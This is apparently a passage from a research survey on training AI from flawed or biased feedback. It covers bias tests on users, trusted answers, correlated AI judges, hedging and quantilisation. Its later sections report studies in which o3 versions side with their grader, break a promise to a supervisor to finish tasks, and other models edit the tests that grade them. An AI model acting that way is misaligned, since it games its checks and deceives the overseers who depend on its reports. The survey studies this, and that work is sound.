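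(n + 2)(n + 3)(n + 4)(n + 5)/24 × 0.9148^(n + 1) ≤ 1/60,

which first holds at n = 260. The bound is very cautious. In simulations, 16 failures were enough for 95% accuracy, which is already better than the guarantee.

In that version the observer also forces the user to keep picking the option. A gentler version lets users choose freely and makes the option fail whenever they pick it. Unbiased users soon stop picking it, so they experience fewer failures, and the observer recognises biased users because they keep picking it. The table shows what each version needed for 95% accuracy.

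| C | Failures a biased user notices at first | Version | Rounds needed | Forced failures for an unbiased user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 in 3,600 | Forced choices | 16.1 | 16.1 |
| 0.01 | 1 in 3,600 | Free choices | 27.0 | 9.6 |
| 3 | 1 in 12 | Forced choices | 18.0 | 18.0 |
| 3 | 1 in 12 | Free choices | 33.9 | 10.2 |
| 4 | 1 in 9 | Forced choices | 23.7 | 23.7 |
| 4 | 1 in 9 | Free choices | Not reached in 600 | Not reached in 600 |

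The test therefore works far beyond the range the theorem covers, but the gentler version fails for a user who overlooks eight out of nine failures.

### When forced failures make no difference

Forced failures do not always reveal a fixed misperception. A user who recognises every failure but only half of all successes (u = 0.5, v = 0) sees true success rates of 0.8 and 0.4 as 0.4 and 0.2. This user looks the same as an unbiased user whose options actually succeed at those lower rates. Both record a forced failure as a failure, and Biechy and colleagues prove that no schedule of forced failures can distinguish them.

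A different intervention could distinguish the two users. Suppose the observer can also force successes, and makes the second option succeed 60% of the time. The unbiased twin learns this rate and switches to the second option from the one they rate at 40%. The biased user perceives a rate of only 30% and doesn't switch. Biechy and colleagues don't analyse such tests. For fixed misperceptions with v above zero, they note that forced failures affect the two users differently, but leave open which interventions would identify the bias.

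### A language model as observer and as user

Biechy and colleagues also tried Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight language model, in both roles. When it observed only the users' choices, with 400 simulated users of each type, it was right between 48.8% and 50.7% of the time. When it also saw a log of forced failures, its accuracy rose to 68% with forced choices and 55% with free ones, after up to 256 rounds. With forced choices, it gave a randomly chosen biased user a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen unbiased one up to 92% of the time, so it could rank users but put the cutoff between the two types in the wrong place. Checking whether the user picks the option again requires no language model and was right 95% of the time in the simulations above.

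Acting as a user, the model received a track record that made it expect a certain success rate, then saw an outcome and reported it. It reported every success correctly, but it reported failures as successes more often as its expectations rose, up to 35% of the time when it expected an 83% success rate. Biechy and colleagues say this closely matches their definition of confirmation bias, but the fitted values (C = 36 and p = 1.17) do not support that. With these values, the formula's upper limit on the probability of registering a failure is above 1 even for a user who expects 95% success, so it has no effect in the range they tested. A user who registers about two thirds of failures is also far from the kind of user the forced-failure theorem covers.

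### Other reasons to persist

Biechy and colleagues' model assumes that every user wants successes, so a user who sticks with a failing option must be misperceiving it. A real user may want something else. Someone who enjoys an assistant's confident manner will keep choosing it despite its wrong answers, and the test will label that preference a bias. The forced failures can show whether a user is biased only if the developer already knows what counts as success for that user, which is often what the developer is trying to learn.

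Habit is a third explanation, and psychologists have found it hard to rule out. Palminteri, Lefebvre and colleagues (2017), in *Confirmation bias in human reinforcement learning*, had two groups of 20 people choose repeatedly between two options. The second group also saw what the rejected option would have paid. In a model fitted to their choices, this group learned more from good results of the option they had chosen and from bad results of the one they had rejected. Sugawara and Katahira (2021), in *Dissociation between asymmetric value updating and perseverance in human reinforcement learning*, ran a similar task with 143 people in each version. The same bias appeared at first, but it vanished when the model allowed for a gradual tendency to repeat earlier choices whatever the outcome.

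*Choice-confirmation bias and gradual perseveration in human reinforcement learning* (2023) later reanalyzed nine experiments with 363 people and found that accounting for their tendency to repeat choices reduced the bias without eliminating it. But this correction is unreliable. Vidal-Perez, Dolan and Moran, in *Learning asymmetry or perseveration?*, simulated people who repeated their choices out of habit and learned equally from good and bad news. When they fitted a model that included both habit and bias to the simulated data, it still showed a confirmation bias in almost every experiment they imitated. Under a stricter test, some published findings of bias no longer held up, but others did, and so did the overall effect. So people probably do have the bias, but psychologists can easily mistake habit for it.

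The human version is also milder than the one in the theorem. Suppose someone moves their estimate of an option 30% of the way towards each good result (scored 1) and 10% of the way towards each bad one (scored 0). An option that succeeds half the time will eventually seem to succeed about 75% of the time. But repeated failures still lower the estimate. Starting from 0.8, it drops below a rival's rating of 0.4 after seven failures. For an unbiased person who moves 30% of the way in both directions, this takes two failures. But we can't identify the bias from the number of failures alone, because an unbiased person who learns more slowly, moving 10% of the way in both directions, also takes seven.

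Forcing people's choices may remove the bias that the test is meant to detect. *Choice explains positivity and confirmation bias* reports four experiments in which the bias appeared only when people chose freely. This favours the gentler test, although that test fails sooner as the bias weakens.

### The cost of testing people

Biechy and colleagues consider even 16 consecutive failures far too disruptive for real use, because people would get frustrated or leave. They would ban fabricated outcomes and limit experiments to low-stakes settings where people have consented and can verify the evidence against their belief.

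Mistaken diagnoses are another drawback of testing users for bias. Suppose 10% of 1,000 users are biased, and the test is wrong for 5% of biased users and 5% of unbiased users. It flags 95 of the 100 biased users and 45 of the 900 others, so about a third of the flagged users are unbiased. Even a correct diagnosis doesn't settle what to do. The introduction to *Moderate confirmation bias enhances decision-making in groups of reinforcement-learning agents* cites research in which confirmation bias improves individual decisions.

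### Choosing more informative questions

Asking a well-chosen question is a milder intervention than arranging a failure. A common rule is to pick the question whose answer is expected to give the learner the most information about the objective. This expected gain is the learner's uncertainty about the answer, minus the average uncertainty about the answer that would remain if the learner knew the objective. Several recent methods use this rule, including the one in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026).

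Suppose a learner thinks accuracy and confidence are equally likely to be the objective. On an ordinary contested question, the overseer picks the confident answer 60% of the time if it wants accuracy and 80% if it wants confidence. Its choice gives the learner an average of 0.035 bits of information about the objective. Now suppose the developer finds a question where the confident answer is obviously wrong, so an overseer who wants accuracy picks it only 5% of the time. If the other figure stays at 80%, the choice gives an average of 0.48 bits, about 14 times as much. If the overseer always picks the confident answer, whatever it wants, its choices give no information about the objective, however the questions are selected.

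Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, apply the rule to gaps in earlier teaching. A person showing a robot how to carry coffee may keep the mug away from a laptop but forget to keep it away from people. An existing method detects features neglected in the demonstrations. Merker and colleagues then discard what the robot had inferred about those features and keep the rest. This leaves the robot uncertain mainly about the neglected features, so the rule picks pairs of movements that differ in them. The robot can also tell the person which feature to pay attention to.

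In simulations, this raised the robot's reward by an average of 13.0% after five questions and 11.3% after ten, compared with standard question selection. In a study with 12 people, the targeted questions and the explanations each improved what the robot learned, and they worked better together.

Directing attention to one feature can leave out how to weigh it against the others. When only one feature needed clarifying, the simulated robots that gave explanations did best after a few questions and then got worse, because the answers lacked this information. One participant was unsure how much to prioritise the named feature over the rest.

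The study with people also gave the robot the correct list of neglected features. In practice the robot has to infer the list, and any mistakes in it will affect the questions it asks. The method is designed for inattention and assumes that the new answers are correct apart from random noise. If a person holds a false belief about what is safe near a laptop, that belief will shape both the demonstrations and the answers, and asking about laptops more often will only increase the robot's confidence in the false belief.

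## Checking feedback against trusted answers

A trusted answer is a judgment known to be correct from a source other than the overseer's ordinary feedback, such as a measurement, an answer key or an expert's careful check. For example, someone who has tested what is safe near a laptop can correct a false belief that more questions would only reinforce. Trusted answers usually cost far more than ordinary feedback, so it matters how few a developer needs.

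### How many answers it takes

The record of an overseer who always picks the confident answer fits both accuracy and confidence, which disagree on 20 of 100 kinds of question. A trusted answer on one of the other 80 kinds fits both objectives, but one on a contested kind rules out one of them. If the developer chooses n questions at random, the chance that at least one is decisive is

1 − (1 − h)^n.

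With h = 0.2, 13 answers give a 94.5% chance and 14 give 95.6%. For other values of h, the number is roughly 3/h:

| Disagreement share h | Random trusted answers for a 95% chance of a decisive one |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5 |
| 20% | 14 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

A developer who can write down two competing objectives needs only one trusted answer to tell them apart. They can compute what each objective recommends on a large set of questions, then get a trusted answer to one where the recommendations differ. Random questions are better for detecting a competing objective that nobody has thought of. If an objective matches 299 random trusted answers, the developer can be 95% confident that it disagrees with the intended one on less than 1% of questions.

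Missing a rare disagreement usually causes little regret. Under the two-world bound, the smallest worst-case regret per question after n random trusted answers is (h/2)(1 − h)^n. After 14 answers, this is about 0.4 points per 100 questions whether h is 20% or 1%, and it peaks at 1.3 points when h is about 7%. This calculation counts every question equally, so it understates the danger if the rare questions are the important ones.

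The number of trusted answers needed grows slowly with the number of wrong candidates. If each of 1,000 wrong candidates disagrees with the intended objective on at least 20% of questions, answers to 45 random questions have a 95% chance of eliminating them all. For a million wrong candidates, 76 answers are enough. These figures assume that every answer is correct. If an expert is right 90% of the time and errs independently, the majority of three answers to questions on which the intended objective and a wrong candidate disagree will favor the intended objective 97% of the time.

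### When only a quarter of the data is genuine

A few trusted answers can also make a large body of unreliable feedback usable. In *Learning from Untrusted Data*, Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant (2016) consider a dataset in which a share α is genuine and the rest could be anything, including data an adversary designed to mislead. When α is one half or less, a list-decodable learner returns a short list of candidates, at least one of which is close to the truth. Semi-verified learning adds a few verified points, which the learner can use to choose from the list.

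Suppose 1,000 annotators split into four groups of 250. One group judges answers by their accuracy, and the other three favour confident answers, long answers and answers with many citations, respectively. If the developer knows that a quarter of the annotators are reliable, the intended objective must be one that 250 annotators follow. There can be at most four separate groups of that size, so the developer has four candidates. If each wrong candidate disagrees with the intended objective on at least 20% of questions, trusted answers to 19 random questions have at least a 95% chance of eliminating all three.

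Real groups overlap, and an adversary can place false data close to the genuine data. Charikar and colleagues' guarantee for estimating an average allows for this. Suppose each data point consists of many numbers, such as one annotator's scores for different qualities, and the genuine points have a standard deviation of at most σ in every direction. If a fraction α of the data is genuine, the list of candidate estimates contains one within about σ/√α of the true average, ignoring constants and logarithms. That distance is 2σ when a quarter of the data is genuine and 10σ when 1% is. False points near the genuine ones can shift the estimate by only a limited amount, and those far away form a separate cluster. Charikar and colleagues expect about log(m) verified points to be enough to choose among m candidates.

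A learner could also produce a list by guessing which data are genuine. If three verified points are enough to learn the answer, it can repeatedly draw three points from the untrusted data and learn from each set. With α = 1/4, one set in 64 is entirely genuine, so 191 sets have a 95% chance of including such a set. But if learning takes 20 points, the learner needs more than three trillion sets for the same chance, so better methods look for structure in the data.

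### A longer list with a smaller error

With the earlier methods, even the best candidate on the list could be far from the truth. Chen, Compton and colleagues (2025), in *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation*, showed in November 2025 that a longer list can contain a candidate as close as the developer likes. Their result is for genuine data from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. To guarantee an error of at most ε, the list needs about

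L = exp(C × ln²(1/α)/ε²)

candidates, where C is a constant. They also prove a lower bound of the same form. The length doesn't depend on the number of dimensions, meaning how many numbers each data point contains.

The proof limits how many candidates the data can support. If a candidate is the true average, every region of the space must contain at least α times as much data as the candidate's distribution predicts. When candidates are far apart, each has its own region where its distribution predicts at least half of the data, so that region must contain at least α/2 of the dataset. With α = 1/4, that is one eighth, so there can be at most eight such candidates. Chen and colleagues show that candidates closer together still use up enough of the data to limit their number.

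However, the limit can be very large. The table uses α = 1/4 and sets all constants to 1, so it shows only how the numbers grow.

| Error ε | Candidates on the list | Trusted points to choose among them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 2,200 | 31 |
| 0.1 | 10^83 | 19,200 |

Estimating an average in d dimensions from trusted points alone takes about d/ε² points, where ε is the error. At an error of 0.1, that is a million points for 10,000 dimensions, and using the untrusted data would remove the need for most of them. With fewer than about 190 dimensions, it would not reduce the number of trusted points needed. Chen and colleagues also give an algorithm for finding the list, but its running time grows at least exponentially with the list's length. For small errors, the result therefore shows what could be learned from the data, but the algorithm would take too long to run.

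### Crowds with few reliable raters

In *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents*, Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar (2016) apply the same idea to a manager who wants the best items from a collection rated by a crowd. A share α of the workers is reliable, and the others may collude. The method looks for large groups of workers who rank items alike. Two workers rarely rate the same items, so it fills in the missing ratings by assuming the ratings follow only a few distinct patterns. The manager then rates some items personally to find out which group to believe.

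If α is below one half, the manager's ratings are necessary, because dishonest workers could copy the reliable workers' pattern of ratings but shuffle which item gets which rating. The manager rates items after everyone else, so dishonest workers can't adapt their false ratings to the manager's.

Suppose the manager wants the best half of the items and will accept an average quality 0.1 below the ideal on a scale from 0 to 1, and a quarter of the workers are reliable. If we ignore constants and logarithmic factors, the manager must rate about 200 items, however large the collection, and each worker must rate about 1.28 million. Steinhardt and colleagues say that only the manager's number is likely to be close to the minimum.

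Many crowdsourcing projects instead test each worker with gold sets, which are questions with known answers. Steinhardt and colleagues point out that gold sets don't suit tasks with many equally good answers, such as drawing an interesting picture. They may also fail when people collude, as students grading each other's work might. Using the manager's own ratings doesn't require an answer key, but it works only if reliable workers roughly agree with the manager's ranking and make independent errors.

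The number of questions each worker answers also matters. In *A Data Prism* (Meister and Valiant, 2017), each worker answers r randomly chosen yes-or-no questions. Suppose r is 2, a quarter of the workers are always right, and the right answers to some pair of questions are both yes. The other workers can split evenly among yes-no, no-yes and no-no. Every combination then appears a quarter of the time, so the data contain no information about the right answers. If r is 3, there are eight combinations, and the right one still appears at least a quarter of the time. Some other combination must then appear less than an eighth of the time, and the learner can rule it out.

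Repeating this for every set of three questions leaves a limited number of substantially different answer keys. A fixed number of trusted answers is then enough to choose a nearly correct one. With ten questions per worker, Meister and Valiant can recover almost all the answers if slightly more than one worker in 1,024 is reliable, but this requires more than 10^20 workers for just 100 questions.

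*Semi-Verified PAC Learning from the Crowd* (Zeng and Shen, 2023) uses trusted answers to remove bad workers. It allows 80% of the crowd to be adversarial, provided each of the other workers has less than a 1 in 80 chance of being wrong on any given question. A wrong answer can then get at most 80.25% of the vote, so the learner accepts any larger majority. When the majority is smaller, the learner can consult a trusted source and drop the workers who were wrong. The number of trusted answers needed doesn't grow with the number of questions.

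This method depends on the reliable workers not sharing the crowd's mistakes. Zeng and Shen cite research in which more than 60% of respondents confidently agreed that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. If confident phrasing misled every annotator, they would vote unanimously for the wrong answer and the learner would never consult the trusted source.

Practical methods for cleaning training data have often needed far more verified examples than these theorems suggest. According to *SAGE* (2026), one earlier method assumes that 20% of the data is verified, or 10,000 images for a common benchmark. *SAGE* is meant to need fewer because it uses verified examples of corrupted data as well as clean data, and the corrupted examples show which regions of the data an attacker has targeted.

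### Safe states and feedback from elsewhere

A developer may also know that feedback is correct in certain situations, which Everitt and colleagues call safe states. For example, engineers could make almost certain that a robot's reward sensor works properly in the laboratory that built it. But in ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent learns a state's reward only by visiting that state, so accurate readings in the laboratory don't help it learn the true reward of being in a shower that short-circuits the sensor.

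Everitt and colleagues therefore consider decoupled feedback, which lets an agent in one state learn the reward of another. A supervisor might evaluate a described situation, or the agent might learn from a story about it. Suppose a robot can visit a kitchen and a shower, each with a true reward of 0 or 1, and at most one of the rooms corrupts feedback. If the robot learns each room's reward only while in that room, and observes 0 in the kitchen and 1 in the shower, then both readings may be right, the kitchen may really be worth 1, or the shower may really be worth 0. With decoupled feedback, the robot receives values for both rooms in each room. If it gets 0 for the kitchen and 1 for the shower in both places, those must be the true values, because at least one room gives accurate feedback.

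Suppose at most q states corrupt feedback. Everitt and colleagues prove that an agent can learn every true reward in finite expected time if it can observe each state's reward from either a safe state or more than 2q states. If q = 2, for example, observations from five states are enough, because at least three must be correct and agree. The result also requires that the agent can get from any state to any other.

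The assumption behind this theorem fits a faulty sensor, whose errors depend on where the agent is. Everitt and colleagues say that human misjudgments probably call for different assumptions. For example, an overseer swayed by confident phrasing will make the same mistake about an answer wherever they judge it.

### Learning the overseer's errors on known tasks

Trusted answers can also show how an overseer tends to go wrong. In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) collect behaviour on tasks whose rewards are already known, then train a model to predict the reward from the behaviour. On a new task, the model predicts the reward from behaviour alone. It needs no explicit theory of the person's errors, because it learns which reward each kind of behaviour usually indicates.

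They prove that, under standard technical assumptions, the predicted reward approaches the probability-weighted average of all rewards compatible with the behaviour. Acting on this prediction gives the best average result possible given that behaviour. Systematic errors do no harm if they leave the goal recognisable. For instance, someone who always points in the opposite direction from what they want is as informative as someone who points at it.

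Schwarzer and colleagues tested the method on a simulated robot arm, using 1,280 training tasks, each with 100 demonstrations and 10,000 labelled states. In one test, the arm had to pick up an object and place it at a goal location, but the demonstrations only gestured towards the goal. A policy trained on the inferred reward covered 82% of the distance to the goal on average, compared with 90% for one trained on the true reward. Methods that imitate demonstrations made no progress.

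Scores fell when there was less trusted data. In a simpler reaching task where demonstrators circled around a wrong point, reducing the data to 80 tasks with 100 labelled states each lowered the score from 93% to 50%. The same reduction lowered the score in the pick-and-place task from 78% to 2%. When the labelled states didn't cover everywhere a policy might go, the model sometimes inferred a reward that the policy could exploit.

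A developer could ask the confident overseer to pick accurate answers to questions with an answer key, and record the choices. If the overseer picks the confident answer every time, the model learns only that these choices are right 80% of the time. It can't tell which 20% are wrong unless something else about the questions distinguishes them. Schwarzer and colleagues don't need to know what the errors are, but their method requires the overseer to behave the same way on new tasks as on the known ones.

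### Agreement is not a trusted answer

When trusted answers are scarce, developers often treat agreement among several evaluators as a substitute. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, calculate when this fails. If two evaluators accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, the share of false claims that both accept is

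p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

If two evaluators each accept 20% of false claims, the share that both accept is 4% when their errors are independent, 8.5% when the correlation between their errors is 0.28, and 20% when it is 1. At a correlation of 1, they never disagree about a false claim, so comparing their verdicts reveals none of the false claims they accept.

Contradictions can reveal some shared errors without trusted answers. An evaluator who accepts both "61 is larger than 72" and "61 is smaller than 72" must be wrong about one. But accepting only the false claim produces no contradiction. In tests of 15 open-weight language models, up to 37% of the claims that two models both labeled true were false, while contradictions alone could show only that at least 11% were false. Gorbett and colleagues found that pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their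 errors, but led to little or no reduction in the share of false claims that both labeled true.

Adding more evaluators doesn't solve this. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, estimate that n evaluators carry as much statistical information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. In their main test, ten AI judges had an average correlation of 0.21 and were worth about 3.5 independent judges. At that correlation, even an unlimited number would be worth fewer than five. Three leading models from different companies were each right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. On the same questions, their majority vote was right 93.3% of the time, barely better than a single judge. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) likewise found that more accurate models share more of their errors.

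Hossain and colleagues measured these correlations by comparing the judges' verdicts with known answers. They recommend using a small set of trusted answers to find shared mistakes before relying on a vote.

### What people find when they check

A developer might try to produce trusted answers by giving people time to research them. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) tested this with 106 freelancers and 48 two-option questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban. Participants gave an initial probability for each option, saw an answer from GPT-4 and revised their estimate. They then researched the question online for about 20 minutes, without using AI, and gave a final probability. They knew that GPT-4 was usually but not always right, and its actual accuracy was 75%.

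One group also received suggestions from the model on how to check the model's answers. This group was right 73% of the time and the other group 74%, which was not a statistically significant difference. On average, neither group did better than someone who accepted every answer from the model.

Doing research also made participants more confident in the model's answer, even when it was wrong, though less so than when it was right. Some explained that they had found nothing to contradict it. Experts reviewed the suggestions for the questions the model got wrong and judged that only 39% were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

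Recchia and colleagues interpret the rise in confidence as confirmation bias. But every participant saw the model's answer before starting their research, so the experiment can't separate the effect of seeing it from the effect of the questions' difficulty. The participants were not specialists and the model is now old, so experts checking current systems might do better or worse, but spending 20 minutes on a judgment isn't enough to make it trustworthy.

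The same paper explains how a person working with an AI can seem to check its answers well without catching its errors. Suppose a person knows the answers to 40% of two-option questions and guesses the rest, scoring 70%. The AI scores 75% on every type of question. If the person answers the questions they know and accepts the AI's answers to the rest, the team scores 85% but catches none of the AI's errors on the questions the person can't answer. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed an influential earlier experiment and concluded that this strategy probably contributed to its good results on factual questions.

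### Questions that nobody can check

The calculations at the start of this section assumed that the developer could get a trusted answer to any question. Suppose instead that trusted answers exist for only 50 of the 100 kinds. Accuracy and confidence still disagree on 20 kinds, but the number of answers the developer needs depends on how many of those 20 are among the 50 with trusted answers.

| Contested kinds among the 50 checkable ones | Contested kinds among the other 50 | Random trusted answers for a 95% chance of a decisive one |
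|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 14 |
| 2 | 18 | 74 |
| 1 | 19 | 149 |
| 0 | 20 | No number is enough |

In the bottom row, the trusted answers are the same under both objectives, so every learner again has a worst-case regret of at least 10 points per 100 questions. The human simulator, which reports what people would believe, is a rival that these trusted answers cannot rule out.

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that training on human approval tends to concentrate errors where people can't detect them, because it removes only the mistakes that reviewers notice. The paper is about using AI agents to research how to make later AI systems safe. Much of this work consists of what the paper calls hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, which lack clear criteria for success and on which human judgment is systematically flawed. One example is deciding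 what an experiment on a small model implies about a much more capable one.

Training on trusted answers could have a similar effect. A learner corrected on every kind of question the developer can check may keep its errors on the rest, and the developer would then see a perfect score. Bowkis and colleagues argue that this can happen but do not measure how often it does. They acknowledge that many errors in current systems are still fairly easy to catch.

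One proposal for studying corrupted feedback is to use tasks that are hard for non-experts but that experts can judge, as in the experiment with law and surgery questions. Another is to test an AI on research problems that scientists solved after its training data ends, so it hasn't seen the answers. Methods that work on these tasks might also work where no expert knows the answer, but confirming this would require a way to evaluate the harder tasks. Debate between AI systems might provide one by breaking a hard question into parts that people can judge, although some of those parts may be just as hard to check.

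In many fields, later experiments eventually expose earlier mistakes and provide trusted answers. Bowkis and colleagues warn against relying on this for the safety of a very capable AI, because people might discover a mistake only after deploying the system, when it could already have done catastrophic harm.

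## What to do when several objectives remain possible

Training goes ahead even when the feedback fits several objectives. If those objectives disagree on a question and nobody can check the answer, the objective that the trained system's answer serves depends on the learner's own tendencies, such as those acquired in earlier training. A developer can leave the choice to those tendencies or decide beforehand how the system should act while the objective is uncertain.

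### What training selects by default

A capable learner can earn high rewards either by doing what its developers intend or by working out what its grader (the program or model that scores its answers) rewards and doing that. The two objectives lead to the same behaviour wherever the grader rewards what the developers intend. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) separates them by changing what a model believes about the grader.

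They generated thousands of fictional documents, such as memos and news articles, about the coding habits that different parties prefer, and trained two copies of a model on them. One copy read that the grader rewards single quotation marks in code and that users prefer double ones. The other copy read the reverse. The measure of interest is

gap = (rate of single quotes when the grader wants single) − (rate of single quotes when the grader wants double).

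A model that always follows the grader has a gap of 1, one that always follows users has a gap of −1, and one that ignores both has a gap of about zero. The documents have to give the grader and users conflicting preferences. In early trials that described only one party's preference, models inferred that other parties wanted the same thing, so a model that adopted the grader's style might have been following users.

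Højmark and colleagues applied this to four stages of a training run of o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025. The run was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training. On average across 14 coding tests, later versions sided more with the grader against each of the other parties, which were users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law. This increase was clear on some tests and uncertain on others. Gaps between the other parties changed much less.

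The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, includes a table showing how often the model broke a promise in a test of honesty. The model must promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but can finish its task only by using it.

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing and leadership wants honesty | Believes the reverse | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
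| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version kept its promise 91% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. A developer who saw only that result could easily conclude that the late version valued honesty.

More training therefore did not bring this learner closer to the intended objective. But the experiment does not show that the learner's tendencies alone caused this. If the grader sometimes rewarded behaviour that the developers did not intend, following the grader earned more reward than pursuing the intended objective. Similarly, a human simulator fits a record with mistakes better than a truthful reporter does. Two other models in the paper learned to earn rewards by editing the tests that graded them. On one coding habit, their average gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 to 86 points in one model and from 2 to 15 in the other.

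The o3 results come from one training run and mostly short tasks. Højmark and colleagues also tested the method on models they had trained to please a particular party. It identified the right party for all three models on simple Python tasks. But on three other tests, the model trained to please users appeared to lean slightly towards the grader.

### Hedging between objectives

A developer can limit the damage from a wrong choice by hedging. In the running example, tossing a coin on the 20 contested kinds of question cuts the worst-case regret from 20 points to 10. A third kind of answer may do better still, if the learner can give it: one that states the right answer firmly but leaves out most of the caveats. This answer loses some points under either objective, because it has too few caveats if the aim is accuracy and is not the most confident answer if the aim is confidence. The table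 includes two versions of this compromise with different losses.

| What the learner does on the 20 contested kinds | Regret if accuracy is the aim | Regret if confidence is the aim | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the confident wrong answer | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Gives the hesitant right answer | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Tosses a coin between them | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Compromises, losing 0.3 per question either way | 6 | 6 | 6 |
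| Compromises, losing 0.2 if accuracy is the aim and 0.6 if confidence is | 4 | 12 | 12 |
| Uses the second compromise five times in seven and the confident answer otherwise | 8.6 | 8.6 | 8.6 |

The two-world bound of 10 points applies to a learner with only two answers to choose from. Adding the first compromise lowers L (the smallest total of the two regrets) from 20 to 12, which lowers the bound to 6.

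Whether a compromise helps depends on its loss under each objective, as a fraction of the loss from choosing the wrong objective outright. If the two fractions add up to less than 1, as 0.2 and 0.6 do, the compromise lowers the worst-case loss, either by itself or mixed with another answer. If both fractions were 0.6, a coin toss between the two objectives would be better.

The mixture should also depend on how much each mistake loses. Suppose a confident wrong answer loses 4 points if the objective is accuracy, and a hesitant answer loses 1 point if the objective is confidence. The learner should then give the confident answer one time in five, which loses an average of 0.8 points per contested question under either objective.

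Hedging can increase the expected loss. A developer who is 80% sure that accuracy is the aim expects to lose 4 points per 100 questions by always answering accurately, and 10 by tossing a coin. The loss from hedging also rises with the number of possible objectives. Under Everitt and colleagues' no-free-lunch theorem, guarding against every possible objective raises the worst-case loss to at least 50 points, so a developer has to rule out some objectives before hedging is worthwhile. A coin toss also makes the wrong choice half the time, which matters if a single wrong choice is irreparable.

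### Quantilisation

Quantilisation requires only a score for each option, whereas hedging requires a list of objectives. The system picks at random from a top share of the options, such as the best tenth, instead of taking the one with the highest score. This protects against a few scores being badly wrong. Jessica Taylor proposed it in a paper that MIRI's *New paper* (2015) announced, giving the example of a system that tries to make money on the stock market without caring whether it causes a crash.

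Picking at random from the top tenth of a trusted distribution, such as the actions people usually take, makes no action more than ten times as likely as it was in that distribution. A disastrous action that people take once in 100,000 choices would therefore come up at most once in 10,000. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to picking from a large heap of apples with one rotten apple in it, and also raises the question of where a trusted distribution would come from.

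Everitt and colleagues proved a guarantee for an agent that moves between n states, of which at most q give corrupt rewards. The agent visits every state, picks one at random from those whose observed reward is at least δ, and stays there. They assume that the agent can reach every state and remain in it, and that high rewards are common, for example that at least half of the states have a true reward of ½ or more.

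If the state it picks is not corrupt, the agent receives at least δ per step. At least (1 − δ)n states pass the threshold, so the chance of picking a corrupt one is at most q/((1 − δ)n). A higher threshold raises the reward from a sound state but leaves fewer sound states to choose from. The best balance is δ = 1 − √(q/n), which gives an average regret per step of at most

1 − (1 − √(q/n))².

If one of 1,000 states is corrupt, the threshold is 0.968 and about 32 states pass it. By accepting any of these, the agent loses about 3% of the reward and has about a 3% chance of picking the corrupt state, so its regret is at most 0.06. The bound rises to 0.19 if 1% of states are corrupt and to 0.69 if 20% are.

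In an earlier example with 100 states, two of them corrupt, agents that settled on the state they considered best lost 0.99 per step. A quantilising agent would pick among the 15 states with an observed reward of at least 0.86. Only one of those is corrupt, so the agent would lose about 0.14 on average.

The agent has to randomise over states rather than actions. Suppose one action leads to a sound state with a reward just below 1, and 99 actions lead to a corrupt state that appears to give a reward of 1 but actually gives 0. An agent that picks actions at random reaches the corrupt state 99% of the time, while a quantilising agent chooses each state with probability one half.

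Everitt and colleagues tested quantilisation on a simulated grid of 25 tiles. One corrupt tile had an observed reward of 1 but a true reward of 0. Depending on the test, the grid also had one, two or four goal tiles with a true reward of 0.9, and the remaining tiles gave 0.1. The table compares the average true reward over 100 runs with the reward expected from choosing uniformly at random among the tiles above the threshold.

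| Goal tiles | Q-learning (a standard method) | Q-learning with softmax randomness | Quantilising, δ = 0.2 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.8 | Even choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.38 | 0.13 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.72 |

Quantilising did much better than the other methods when there were several goal tiles. With one goal tile, all three thresholds select the same two tiles, so they should give the same result, but their results differ by too much to be chance. Something other than the rule as defined must have affected those runs. The guarantee doesn't cover this grid, since most of its tiles have low rewards.

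Most real tasks do not let an agent collect rewards by staying in one place. Everitt and colleagues also give a general version that chooses among whole policies. It ensures that the policies draw their rewards from different states, because otherwise the agent might only be choosing among many routes to the same corrupt state. They say this version is unsuitable for practical use, and its guarantee is weak when an agent spends most of its time travelling between rewards.

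Recent experiments have tested simpler, related methods. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) studied models that turn images and instructions into physical actions. The system scored 75 candidates and spread its choice over several high-scoring ones. No single amount of spreading was best for both completing tasks safely and avoiding violations under every type of scoring error, and the paper calls the benefit modest. The method in *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) lowers the scores of atypical answers, where a reward model is more likely to be wrong, and then still picks the answer with the highest score.

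All of these methods work best when overrated options are rare, but the confident overseer's mistakes are common. If 30% of a model's candidate answers to a contested question are confident and wrong, and the overseer scores those highest, every answer in the top-scoring tenth will be confident and wrong. Such answers are also typical, so a penalty for atypical answers would not lower their scores.

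### A debate that allows for the overseer's errors

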